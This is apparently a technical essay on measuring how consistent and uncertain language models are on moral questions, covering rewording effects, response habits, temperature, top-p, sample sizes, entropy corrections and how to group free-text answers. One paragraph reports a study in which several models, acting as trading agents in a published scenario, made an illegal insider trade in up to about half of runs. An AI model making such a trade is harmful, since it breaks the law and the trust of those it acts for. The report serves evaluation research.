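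Those models are long obsolete. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 newer models on the same six forms of 302 MoralChoice dilemmas, with ten samples per form. The pooled choices were more lopsided than in 2023, and 19 of the 22 models usually favoured the action that follows the moral rule. A lopsided pooled distribution leaves less room for either kind of spread, so current models probably answer more consistently across these forms than the old ones did. They may still be inconsistent across other forms.

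Trivia questions have an answer key, so researchers can test whether asking in several ways improves the uncertainty score. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) held the number of samples fixed and spread them over paraphrases of the question. The resulting scores predicted errors better than scores from repeating the original question, with no loss of accuracy. One of their settings used six paraphrases with one sample each. This estimates the pooled distribution with few samples, but it can't separate variation between wordings from variation within a wording, because each wording is sampled only once. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also generates one response per paraphrase, and attributes the entropy of the results to the input. Unless the decoding is greedy, some of that entropy will come from sampling.

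### How often a rewording changes the verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind on everyday dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. The models ran at a temperature of 0.4, and each model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post served as the reference.

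Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Changes in point of view either retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", or kept the first person but removed all traces of Reddit. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict.

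They also varied the instructions for answering, which they call the protocol. In one version the model had to explain before giving a verdict, in another the instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, and in a third the model received the story with no instructions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 72B | All |
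|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edit | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in system message | 39.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 47.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |

Surface edits changed verdicts about as often as simply asking again, except perhaps with GPT-4.1. Changing the point of view changed them much more often. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same through every surface edit but changed with the point of view. Across all the rewritten stories, 58% of verdict changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

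The point-of-view result is confounded because the models judged the retold stories under different instructions, with labels such as "Main_At_Fault" in place of Reddit's abbreviations. Moving identical instructions from one message to another changed 22.5% of verdicts, so the new labels may well account for part of the 24.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything in the story. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the two experiments used different mixes of dilemmas. When the story changed, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time. More than half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, but the protocol experiment used equal numbers of each kind. It therefore had a much larger share of the kinds that flip easily, and we should expect higher flip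 rates there whatever the change. The 55% figure for bare stories also depends on inferring verdicts from free-form advice, and human coders agreed only moderately on how to do that. But some of the change was clearly real. Without instructions, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of answers gave no verdict.

Longer reasoning did not make the verdicts consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) on the protocol sample, and 19.4% of verdicts flipped. That is close to the rates for the ordinary models when the instructions were moved or the explanation came before the verdict.

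### Separating the stance from response habits

A flip rate doesn't show what made the verdict change. In the main experiment, Huang looked for the cause by running 1.35 million trials with twenty dilemmas on Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

Answering "yes" to an ordinary yes-or-no question affirms the question, uses the word "yes", and often picks the option printed first. Changing "approve" to "oppose" can show that something besides the model's stance affects the answer, but not which of these three features is responsible. Huang therefore independently varied the question's polarity ("Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?"), which answer came first, and whether the letter A stood for yes or no, producing eight forms of the question.

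Score each answer Y as +1 if it affirms the question and −1 if it denies it. Four averages over the eight forms then separate the stance from the habits:

| Quantity | Average of | A value of +1 means the model always |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Y, with the sign reversed for "oppose" | favours the act |
| Label pull | Y, with the sign reversed where A means no | picks the letter A |
| Position pull | Y, with the sign reversed where "no" comes first | picks the first option |
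| Verdict pull | Y as it stands | affirms the question |

A model that always picks A has a label pull of +1 and scores zero on the other three measures. Each setting of one factor occurs equally often with every setting of the others, so each habit cancels out of the averages that measure something else.

With plain yes-or-no answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning said "no" about 85% of the time across the two opposite questions, a bias of −0.70. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", this bias disappeared (+0.04), although the model then favoured the letter B. The word "no" was probably the cause, but only 11 dilemmas gave enough usable answers for the comparison with letters.

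GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. The difference between its yes-or-no answers to "approve" and "oppose" was only −0.08, which suggests little bias. With letters, however, it had a verdict pull of +0.42, so it affirmed about 71% of the questions regardless of the direction of their wording. A researcher who had only swapped the verbs would have missed this.

The 0.42 depends on the pair of questions as well as on the model. "Approve" and "oppose" are not strict opposites, since a person can decline to do either, and Huang calls them only "intended complements". When a follow-up formed the opposite questions by rewording the whole sentence instead of swapping one verb, Luna's verdict pull fell to +0.13, and its confidence interval included zero.

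Reasoning reduced some habits more than others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no difference 0.70 closer to zero. In Luna, it reduced the verdict pull from 0.42 to 0.22 but left the yes-or-no difference unchanged, so the simple test would have shown no improvement.

### Why a bias near zero can mislead

A small bias may mean that wording doesn't affect the model. It may also mean that the dilemmas were too easy for wording to matter. Huang distinguishes these cases by fitting two numbers to each model. The starting point is the model's stance θ on each dilemma, which comes from the rating formats and runs from −1 to +1, with 0 as a tie. The probability of choosing the act is then a logistic function of

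(θ ± m) / s,

where the sign depends on the form of the question. The parameter m is the framing susceptibility, which is how far the form shifts the stance. The parameter s is called decisiveness, and a *smaller* s means a more decisive model, because dividing by a small number pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

For example, a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1 would choose the act more than 99% of the time under both forms on a dilemma where its stance is 0.8. On a tied dilemma, it would choose the act 88% of the time under one form and 12% under the other. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but the clear-cut dilemma hides the bias. Huang calls this saturation.

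If the model is twice as decisive (s = 0.05), the tied dilemma splits 98/2 under one form and 2/98 under the other. Each form alone has an entropy of 0.09 nats, which most people would read as confidence, but the two forms give opposite verdicts and their pooled entropy is 0.69 nats. A sufficiently decisive model can therefore have low entropy within each wording even when its stance is exactly zero.

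Near-zero bias arose in three different ways in Huang's panel. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, where any susceptibility ought to show. Its fitted m for the answer word was −0.03, which is good evidence of robustness, though the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and according to the fit, its small overall bias came from large, opposing effects of word and position. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data provide little evidence about its susceptibility.

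### Which rewordings ought to make no difference

Pooling makes sense only if the wordings express the same question. Reversing the options, relabelling them, or moving the instructions clearly leaves the question unchanged, and so does adding irrelevant scene-setting. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short unrelated passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before MoralChoice dilemmas. The probability of choosing an action moved by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters, but the fourth was GPT-4.1.

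A good translation should also count as a rewording of the same question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that changing only the language of the story, between English and Chinese, altered 12–28% of verdicts on Reddit dilemmas across nine models. Some of these changes would also appear in a second run in the same language.

Other changes add information that may bear on the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking a rule, describe a victim's suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with a relative. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. The 132 people in their survey shifted in the same direction, by 8 to 12 points. An uncertainty estimate should not average over such versions, because a model can give different answers about smuggling medicine for a stranger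 and for one's own child without being inconsistent.

Whether a difference is relevant can itself be a moral question. A strict impartialist would say kinship should not change the verdict and count the shift as an error. Changes in point of view are also debatable, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a story can subtly change who seems to be acting and with what intent. In one of their examples, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Replacing the closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of four models to switch from blaming no one to blaming him. The events were the same, but his lack of self-doubt is arguably evidence about how he treated her.

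Moral terms need the same care, because an act can be acceptable without being something one should do. Huang's rating formats used "acceptable", "right" or "should", and this choice was the largest source of variation between formats, at 44.6%, whereas the numerical scale contributed 2–3%. Part of the variation from word choice may reflect a real difference in meaning. The 9.8% share for chance variation therefore shows that resampling captures little of the variation, but not that the rest is inconsistency.

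### A small balanced set

For most purposes, eight forms are enough. On assisted dying, a researcher could cross these settings:

- "Is it morally permissible for the doctor to help?" or "Is it morally wrong for the doctor to help?"
- "yes or no" or "no or yes" in the instructions
- the verdict before the explanation, or after it

"Permissible" and "wrong" are better opposites than "approve" and "oppose", because in ordinary usage an act is one or the other. The story stays the same in all eight forms. Explanation order changed more than a fifth of verdicts in the Reddit study, so it is worth including. Surface edits to the story changed few verdicts and can be left out. Anyone who suspects that letters or other labels matter can add them as a fourth setting, which adds eight more forms.

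Before pooling the answers, the researcher has to convert them into verdicts, so that "no" to the question about wrongness counts as "permissible". Otherwise a perfectly consistent model would appear to split evenly. After conversion, a model that always answers "no" would have a within-wording spread of zero and a between-wording spread of 0.69, which correctly indicates that its response is fixed but its verdict changes with the wording.

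Five samples for each of the eight forms make 40 in total, the number that Wang and colleagues drew for the self-consistency vote. It is best to report the eight shares along with the two kinds of spread, because the shares show when a single form differs from the rest, as in the example with 0.98 and 0.10, and that form's wording should then be checked. With so few samples, a small between-wording spread is weak evidence that wording affects the answer. A model that splits evenly under every form would still show about 0.10 nats between forms, because five draws rarely match the true shares.

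## Setting the temperature and the number of samples

After choosing the eight forms, a researcher has to pick a temperature and the number of samples to draw. Both choices can make a model look more or less certain, even though the model and the question stay the same.

### What temperature does to a single token

Before each draw, the model gives every token *k* in its vocabulary a score z_k, called a logit. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

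p_T(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that you can get the same result without the logits by raising the ordinary probabilities each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1.

Suppose a model has to answer in one word, and at temperature 1 it gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8 and "wrong" 0.2, so the odds are 4 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, making them 16 to 1.

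| Temperature | Odds | Share of "permissible" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.008 |

An entropy of 0.008 looks like near-certainty and 0.64 looks like a coin toss, but every row describes the same model answering the same question. (Huang's decisiveness parameter has a similar place in its formula, but it describes how a model behaves, whereas temperature is a setting that the researcher controls.)

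Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature never changes which token is the most probable, and that the entropy of a one-token choice never falls as temperature rises. If there are two possible answers, temperature also leaves the ranking of questions by entropy unchanged, because it multiplies the log-odds of every question by the same factor. With three answers, the ranking can change. A question whose answers split 0.5/0.5/0 has an entropy of 0.69 at every temperature. One whose answers split 0.6/0.2/0.2 at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.95 at that temperature but 0.60 at 0.5, so it ranks as more uncertain than the first question only at the higher temperature.

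Even with two answers, the ranking holds only for exact probabilities. At temperature 0.2, ten samples from the 80/20 model will all agree 99% of the time, so the question will look like one on which the model is almost certain. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), an early paper on estimating uncertainty from the text of the samples alone, notes that such methods should not work at all at very low temperatures.

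### Why long answers behave differently

Most answers to moral questions include reasons. If the verdict comes first, it is still close to a one-token choice. If the reasons come first, the probability of a verdict is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it:

P(verdict) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(verdict given that reasoning).

The software applies the temperature to each token separately, which can change a verdict's total probability in unexpected ways. For example, the opening words of an answer on assisted dying might select one of four lines of reasoning. One starts from the duty not to kill, has a probability of 0.4 and always ends in "wrong". The other three start from the patient's autonomy, the relief of suffering and the doctor's duty of care. Each has a probability of 0.2 and always ends in "permissible".

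| Temperature | Share of "wrong" | Share of "permissible" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Here the leading verdict changes between temperatures 1 and 0.5. At high temperatures, "permissible" leads because the probabilities of its three routes add up, but at low temperatures the verdict of the single most probable route leads. The entropy also rises slightly as the temperature falls from 2 to 0.5, which is impossible for a one-token choice.

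Mattei and Loureiro demonstrate the second effect with a toy model that writes two binary tokens. The first token is 1 with a probability of 0.51. The second token is almost evenly split after a 1 (51/49) and almost certain after a 0 (99/1). Lowering the temperature makes the model start with 1 more often, so the second token is more often the almost even one. As a result, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy of the two-token text from 1.05 to 1.08 nats. Rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would avoid the problem but require a sum over every possible text. The effect is small in the toy model, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models.

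### Cutting off the less likely tokens

Many systems also use top-p, or nucleus, sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and discards the rest. It then rescales the remaining probabilities. A top-p of 1 keeps every token.

Top-p sampling is useful for fluent prose because it removes thousands of very unlikely tokens, but it can also remove a verdict. If "permissible" has a probability of 0.95 and "wrong" has 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 removes "wrong", and the entropy drops from 0.20 to zero. Top-p also interacts with temperature. *Generating with Confidence* used the default settings for Llama 2, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. At that temperature, a split between "permissible" and "wrong" that is 80/20 at temperature 1 becomes 91/9. If the software then applies a top-p of 0.9, it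 removes "wrong", and every sample will be "permissible".

To compare entropies from two models, you need to know the temperature and number of samples used for each. If a provider doesn't let users change these settings, or doesn't disclose them, the score applies to the product as the provider has set it up.

### Choosing a temperature with an answer key

On factual questions, a researcher can find a good temperature by trial, as Kuhn and colleagues did for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Higher temperatures made the samples less accurate but more varied, which should cover the possible answers better. The AUROC was highest at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. The later *Nature* study used a temperature of 1.

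The best temperature for one model or set of questions doesn't reliably transfer to another. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on four sets of questions. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on the arithmetic set SVAMP. With the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), which is about sampling several answers in general, reports that the best setting can differ substantially even from one question to the next.

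Cecere and colleagues propose drawing each of five samples at a different temperature (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1). Their benchmark was the best single temperature for each combination of model and dataset, chosen using the test answers. The mixture's AUROC was on average 3.8% below this benchmark, compared with 5.3% for a single temperature chosen for its performance on other models and datasets, and 5.9% for one chosen at random. Cecere and colleagues call the mixture statistically equal to the benchmark, which seems generous for some combinations. For semantic entropy with Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.75 with the mixture and 0.82 with the best single temperature.

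*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* finds that the usual fixed temperatures give poorly calibrated scores, and proposes keeping a single temperature but optimising it. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' answers, reports the lowest calibration error at a temperature of 0.7 for most of the judges, and the worst results at 0.

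These researchers disagree about the remedy, but they all choose it by checking which answers were right. A contested moral question doesn't allow that check. We can compute the entropy of the assisted-dying answers at 0.3, 0.7 and 1, but nothing in the three numbers shows which is best. It is common to describe low temperatures as hiding uncertainty and high ones as adding noise. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) does so for the steps of a chain of reasoning. The description presupposes a correct amount of uncertainty, and in that paper accuracy provides the standard. (The trend there was weak even so. The paper's entropy signal separated more accurate from less accurate answers by 23.1 percentage points at 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.)

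### Ways round the missing key

One could tune the temperature on trivia, or on moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and then use it on contested moral questions. The results of Cecere and colleagues suggest that using a temperature tuned on one factual dataset for another lowers performance modestly on average, though the drop can be large in particular cases. With Falcon-40B on SVAMP, semantic entropy scored 0.77 at the best temperature and 0.65 at the one taken from another dataset. There is no comparable estimate for a move from trivia to ethics. Easy moral questions are hard to tune on because a good model gets almost all of them right, and a researcher needs a fair number of errors to tell at which temperature the uncertainty estimate detects them best.

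Mixing temperatures doesn't avoid the choice either, because the researcher would then have to choose a range, again without a test to guide the choice. For the one-token 80/20 question, the five temperatures of Cecere and colleagues give an average share of 0.91 and an entropy of 0.29, about the same as a single temperature of 0.59. Five temperatures from 0.1 to 2 would give an entropy of 0.48.

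If the score is meant to measure how predictable the model's answers are, the right temperature is the one at which people will use the model. For example, a hospital that runs its advice service at a temperature of 0.7 should measure the spread of answers at 0.7, with the same top-p.

If the target is human disagreement, a researcher can compare how often the model gives each answer with how often people do. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) compares the distribution of human annotators' labels with that of GPT-3.5, which labelled texts in subjective classification tasks ten times each, at temperatures near 0, at 0.8 and at 2. On a question that splits the public evenly, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut the 80/20 model's divergence from public opinion from 0.22 to 0.06. But raising the temperature flattens every distribution, including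 those for questions on which people agree. In a one-token choice, it also can't make a model that favours the less popular answer favour the more popular one, because it never changes which answer is more likely.

### Three studies that seem to conflict

Three groups have varied the temperature on moral questions. One concluded that moral consistency doesn't depend on temperature, another that moral robustness falls rapidly as temperature rises, and the third that temperature can change a model's rate of lawbreaking by 48 percentage points. These results are largely compatible because each group measured something different.

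In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tested consistency on 500 moral questions. They asked either the same question five times or five paraphrases of it, and scored how similar the answers were (the next section explains the score). Consistency fell as the temperature rose when they repeated the same question, but barely changed when they used paraphrases. They concluded that consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and that adjusting the temperature can't fix inconsistency.

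The paraphrase result is what we should expect if most of the disagreement comes from wording. Take the earlier example of a model that answers "wrong" with probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.10 under four wordings, and treat the answers as one-token choices:

| Temperature | Within-wording spread | Between-wording spread | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

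Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates the spread within each wording, but it also moves the odd wording further from the others, so the total spread hardly changes. Mattei and Loureiro note more generally that a higher temperature spreads out the distribution for each input without necessarily spreading out the average of those distributions. This is only a likely explanation of Bonagiri and colleagues' result, because they compared whole answers instead of verdicts. Their conclusion holds for answers across paraphrases but not for repeated runs of one prompt, which people usually use to compute semantic entropy.

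In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) told 15 models to play 100 characters and repeatedly rate the 30 items of a standard moral questionnaire from 0 to 5. They measured robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings of the same item. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the standard deviation, and robustness goes to infinity by definition. If a model at temperature 1 rated every item 4 with a probability of 0.8 and 5 with a probability of 0.2, its robustness would be 2.5. At temperature 0.1, the same model's robustness would be about 1,000.

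The rapid fall with temperature that Costa and colleagues measured on five OpenAI models is therefore mostly arithmetic. The differences between characters' average ratings changed less. These correspond to the between-wording spread, except that different characters *should* give different ratings. The arithmetic also affects their comparison of models, which they ran at temperature 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about 33 times as robust as the least robust models. The differences between the OpenAI models grew as the temperature fell, although their order stayed the same, so the factor of 33 would probably be smaller at temperature 1.

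In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) measured how often seven models made an illegal trade in a published scenario where a trading agent can act on inside information. They ran the scenario 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, which raised the entropy from 0.21 to 0.69. Its rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate went from 1.7% to about 30%, while Mistral Small 3.2's drifted downwards within a range of 59–76%. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never made the trade at any temperature. Libert and colleagues point out that training may have taught these models to recognise this well-known scenario.

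Unlike the results on robustness, the DeepSeek figures can't be a by-product of how the measure works. In a one-token choice, the rarer option becomes steadily more common as the temperature rises, but it never overtakes the other option or becomes rarer again. Its share can rise and then fall only when the outcome depends on a longer text, as in the example with four lines of reasoning. However, the evidence comes from only one scenario, and the largest shift occurred in only one model.

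Libert and colleagues also repeated whole batches of 300 runs at fixed temperatures and found differences of 3–10 percentage points. If these are gaps between the highest and lowest of their six batches, they are about what chance would produce, since the expected gap at a true rate of 50% is about seven points. More surprisingly, the differences were no smaller at temperature 0, where repeated runs should in theory be identical. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore does not guarantee that someone else can reproduce the verdict.

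### How many samples

For factual questions, Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples per question were often enough, and Cecere and colleagues drew only five. Such small numbers suit a test that ranks thousands of questions, where errors in the individual scores tend to cancel out, but they are too small to support a claim about the model's verdict on one question.

The plain entropy estimate is also biased downward, as McCabe and Huang noted. With ten samples, it averages 0.44 instead of 0.50 for a true 80/20 split, and 0.15 instead of 0.20 for a 95/5 split. The bias is worse when there are many possible answers, because a small batch misses more of them.

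McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the bias on language models and tested corrections borrowed from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. The Chao–Shen correction starts from f₁, the number of clusters with only one sample. The estimated coverage, C = 1 − f₁/n, is roughly the share of the model's answers that belong to clusters already seen. The corrected entropy is

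H = −Σ C*pᵢ* ln(C*pᵢ*) / [1 − (1 − C*pᵢ*)ⁿ].

Multiplying by C reserves some probability for unseen clusters. The denominator gives more weight to rare clusters, since *n* samples would often miss them. For ten samples split into clusters of six, three and one, C is 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

McCabe and colleagues' own version estimates the total number of clusters, partly from how strongly the answers imply one another. They measured error against the entropy from 100 samples. On a set of biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates from 1.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. It gave the most accurate entropy estimates for all five models on all four datasets, though none of the models had more than 12 billion parameters.

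This correction is worth using when samples can reach many different verdicts, but it is less suitable for a choice between "permissible" and "wrong". For a 9–1 split, the Chao–Shen formula raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53 because it treats the single odd answer as evidence of verdicts not yet sampled. With only two possible verdicts, both have already appeared. The formula also returns zero for a unanimous batch, when an overconfident reading is most likely.

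For unanimous batches, it is better to ask how common another verdict could be. If other verdicts have a true share of *q*, all *n* samples will agree with a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for *q* at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Unanimous samples | Other verdicts could have up to | Entropy at that limit (two verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.69 |
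| 10 | 26% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.40 |
| 40 | 7% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.13 |

Ten identical answers are compatible with a model that would answer differently a quarter of the time. It takes 299 identical answers to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of different answers below 1%.

A single dissenting answer doesn't make the entropy estimate much more precise. In the earlier example, 19 of 20 samples said yes to assisted dying, with an entropy of 0.20. The exact binomial interval for the share of "no" runs from 0.1% to 25%, so the entropy could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.56.

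These limits apply only to the temperature at which the researcher drew the samples. At a temperature of 0.2, the 80/20 model would give 100 identical answers about 91% of the time, so a report of 100 unanimous samples means little without the temperature.

### A procedure

For a two-verdict question such as assisted dying, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, fix a reference setting of temperature 1 and top-p 1. At this setting the software samples from the model's own probabilities without changing them, and other researchers can reproduce it. This is a convention. Nothing shows that the resulting entropy is the correct one.
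2. Draw 20 samples for each of the eight forms, or 160 in total, and convert them into verdicts.
3. Repeat this at 0.3 and 0.7, and at the temperature people will actually use if it is a different one. For a large set of questions, a random subset is enough for this sweep.
4. Report the leading verdict, the within-wording spread and the between-wording spread at every temperature. If the leading verdict changes, report that instead of picking one. If only the within-wording spread shrinks at low temperatures, the model has become more repetitive under each wording, but its verdict still depends on the wording.
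5. Give an exact binomial interval for the share of each verdict under each form. Avoid the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the observed answers. Resampling a unanimous batch always produces another unanimous batch, so the interval has zero width. If all 160 samples agree, other verdicts can have an average share of up to 1.9% across the eight forms, but the limit for any single form is still 14%.

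## Grouping the answers

Grouping sampled answers takes no judgement when the prompt demands a "yes" or "no". But people who ask a model for moral advice usually get several paragraphs, and a person or a program has to decide which answers count as the same before anyone can compute an entropy.

Two answers to "What is the capital of France?" are the same if they name the same city, whatever else they contain. It is less clear when two answers to a moral question are the same, because they can agree that an act is wrong and disagree about why, what to do instead, how wrong it is, or what would make it acceptable. Which of these differences matter depends on what the score is for.

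### One set of answers, several entropies

The following case is invented. A dying man has refused further treatment. His daughter asks the nurse about it, and a researcher asks a model whether the nurse may lie to her. Of twenty samples:

- 18 say no. Seven of these argue that lying wrongs the daughter, five that she would stop trusting the staff if she found out, four that the nurse can simply decline to answer, and two that professional rules forbid it.
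- One says yes, to spare her distress.
- One is a non-verdict. It lists points on both sides and suggests talking to the father first.

The answers also recommend different actions. Suppose eight of the 18 "no" answers tell the nurse to decline to answer, six to ask the father for permission to tell his daughter, and four to tell the daughter the truth.

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
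|---|---|---|
| Verdict, non-verdict dropped | 18, 1 | 0.21 |
| Verdict | 18, 1, 1 | 0.39 |
| Recommended act | 8, 7, 4, 1 | 1.21 |
| Verdict and reason | 7, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.57 |
| Everything the answer says | twenty clusters of 1 | 3.00 |

Grouping by verdict suits most of the targets discussed earlier. It measures how predictable the verdict is and allows a comparison with surveys, which mostly collect verdicts. If there is a correct answer to whether the nurse may lie, this grouping should also be used to estimate the chance that the verdict is correct.

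Grouping by act measures how predictable the advice is, which may matter more to the nurse. The 18 "no" answers give the same verdict, but following some of them would reveal the father's decision without his permission, and following others would keep it private. The non-verdict belongs in the cluster of answers that recommend asking the father, since an answer can recommend an act without settling whether lying is wrong.

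Grouping by verdict and reason is useful if the justification has to be stable too, as when a hospital ethics service gives written reasons. Before rounding, the entropy of this grouping (1.57) equals the entropy of the verdicts (0.39) plus the average entropy of the reasons within each verdict (1.17), so about three-quarters of it comes from differing reasons for the same verdict. The total therefore overstates the doubt about whether the nurse may lie, and several independent reasons for the same verdict might even support that verdict.

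Reasons also have no natural level of detail at which to group them. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) scores rationales by whether they appeal to consequences or to duties, separately from the choice the model made. Under that scheme, the seven answers about wronging the daughter and the two about professional rules would probably all count as appeals to duty, and merging them would lower the entropy to 1.33.

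Some evidence suggests that models' verdicts are a poor guide to their reasons. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They inferred how strongly a model favoured each of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy, from the options it chose. They also had the model write 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma, most important first, and ranked the values by how early they appeared. The two rankings correlated only weakly. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because rankings from argument lists of different lengths also tended to correlate weakly with each other.

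### What to do with non-verdicts

A researcher can give non-verdicts their own cluster, drop them, or report them separately. In the nurse case, the result is either 0.39 or 0.21, depending on how the researcher treats a single non-verdict.

Giving them their own cluster combines two quantities. If *q* is the share of non-verdicts, then

H = *h*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × H(verdicts among the committed answers),

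where *h*(*q*) is the entropy of the split between non-verdicts and verdicts. For the nurse this is 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.39. The combined score can't distinguish a model that says "no" half the time and declines to answer the other half from one that splits evenly between "no" and "yes". Both have an entropy of 0.69, but only the second contradicts itself.

Dropping non-verdicts can be worse. If 18 of 20 samples decline to answer and the other two say "no", the entropy is zero, and the model looks certain based on only two samples. Reporting *q* along with the number of committed answers and their entropy avoids both problems, and readers can still calculate the combined figure.

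The choice matters most when people ask for advice in an open-ended way. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, 21.0% of the answers were non-verdicts. That share fell to 2.0% with the instructions in the system message and to 0.2% when the models had to explain before giving a verdict. Huang also collected free text, but asked the models to state a decision between two courses of action. Two judge models both found a committed decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers.

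The studies used different models and dilemmas, but asking for a decision probably explains most of the contrast, because the rate of non-verdicts also fell sharply within van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study when the prompt asked for a verdict. Entropy measured when the prompt demands a decision therefore may not describe the answers someone gets by telling a chatbot about a family quarrel. If 21% of the samples on a question are non-verdicts, they contribute 0.51 nats to the combined score even when all the other answers agree.

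Non-verdicts also differ in moral content. "I can't advise on this" has none, whereas "It depends on whether her father asked for secrecy" is close to two verdicts, one for each possibility. A follow-up that supplies the missing fact would show whether the model then gives a verdict.

### Where entailment goes wrong

The two-way entailment rule that separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" can also separate long moral answers that reach the same verdict. "No, because she would stop trusting the staff" implies "No", but "No" doesn't imply anything about trust. Applied strictly to the nurse case, the rule could produce twenty clusters and an entropy of 3.00, the maximum for twenty samples.

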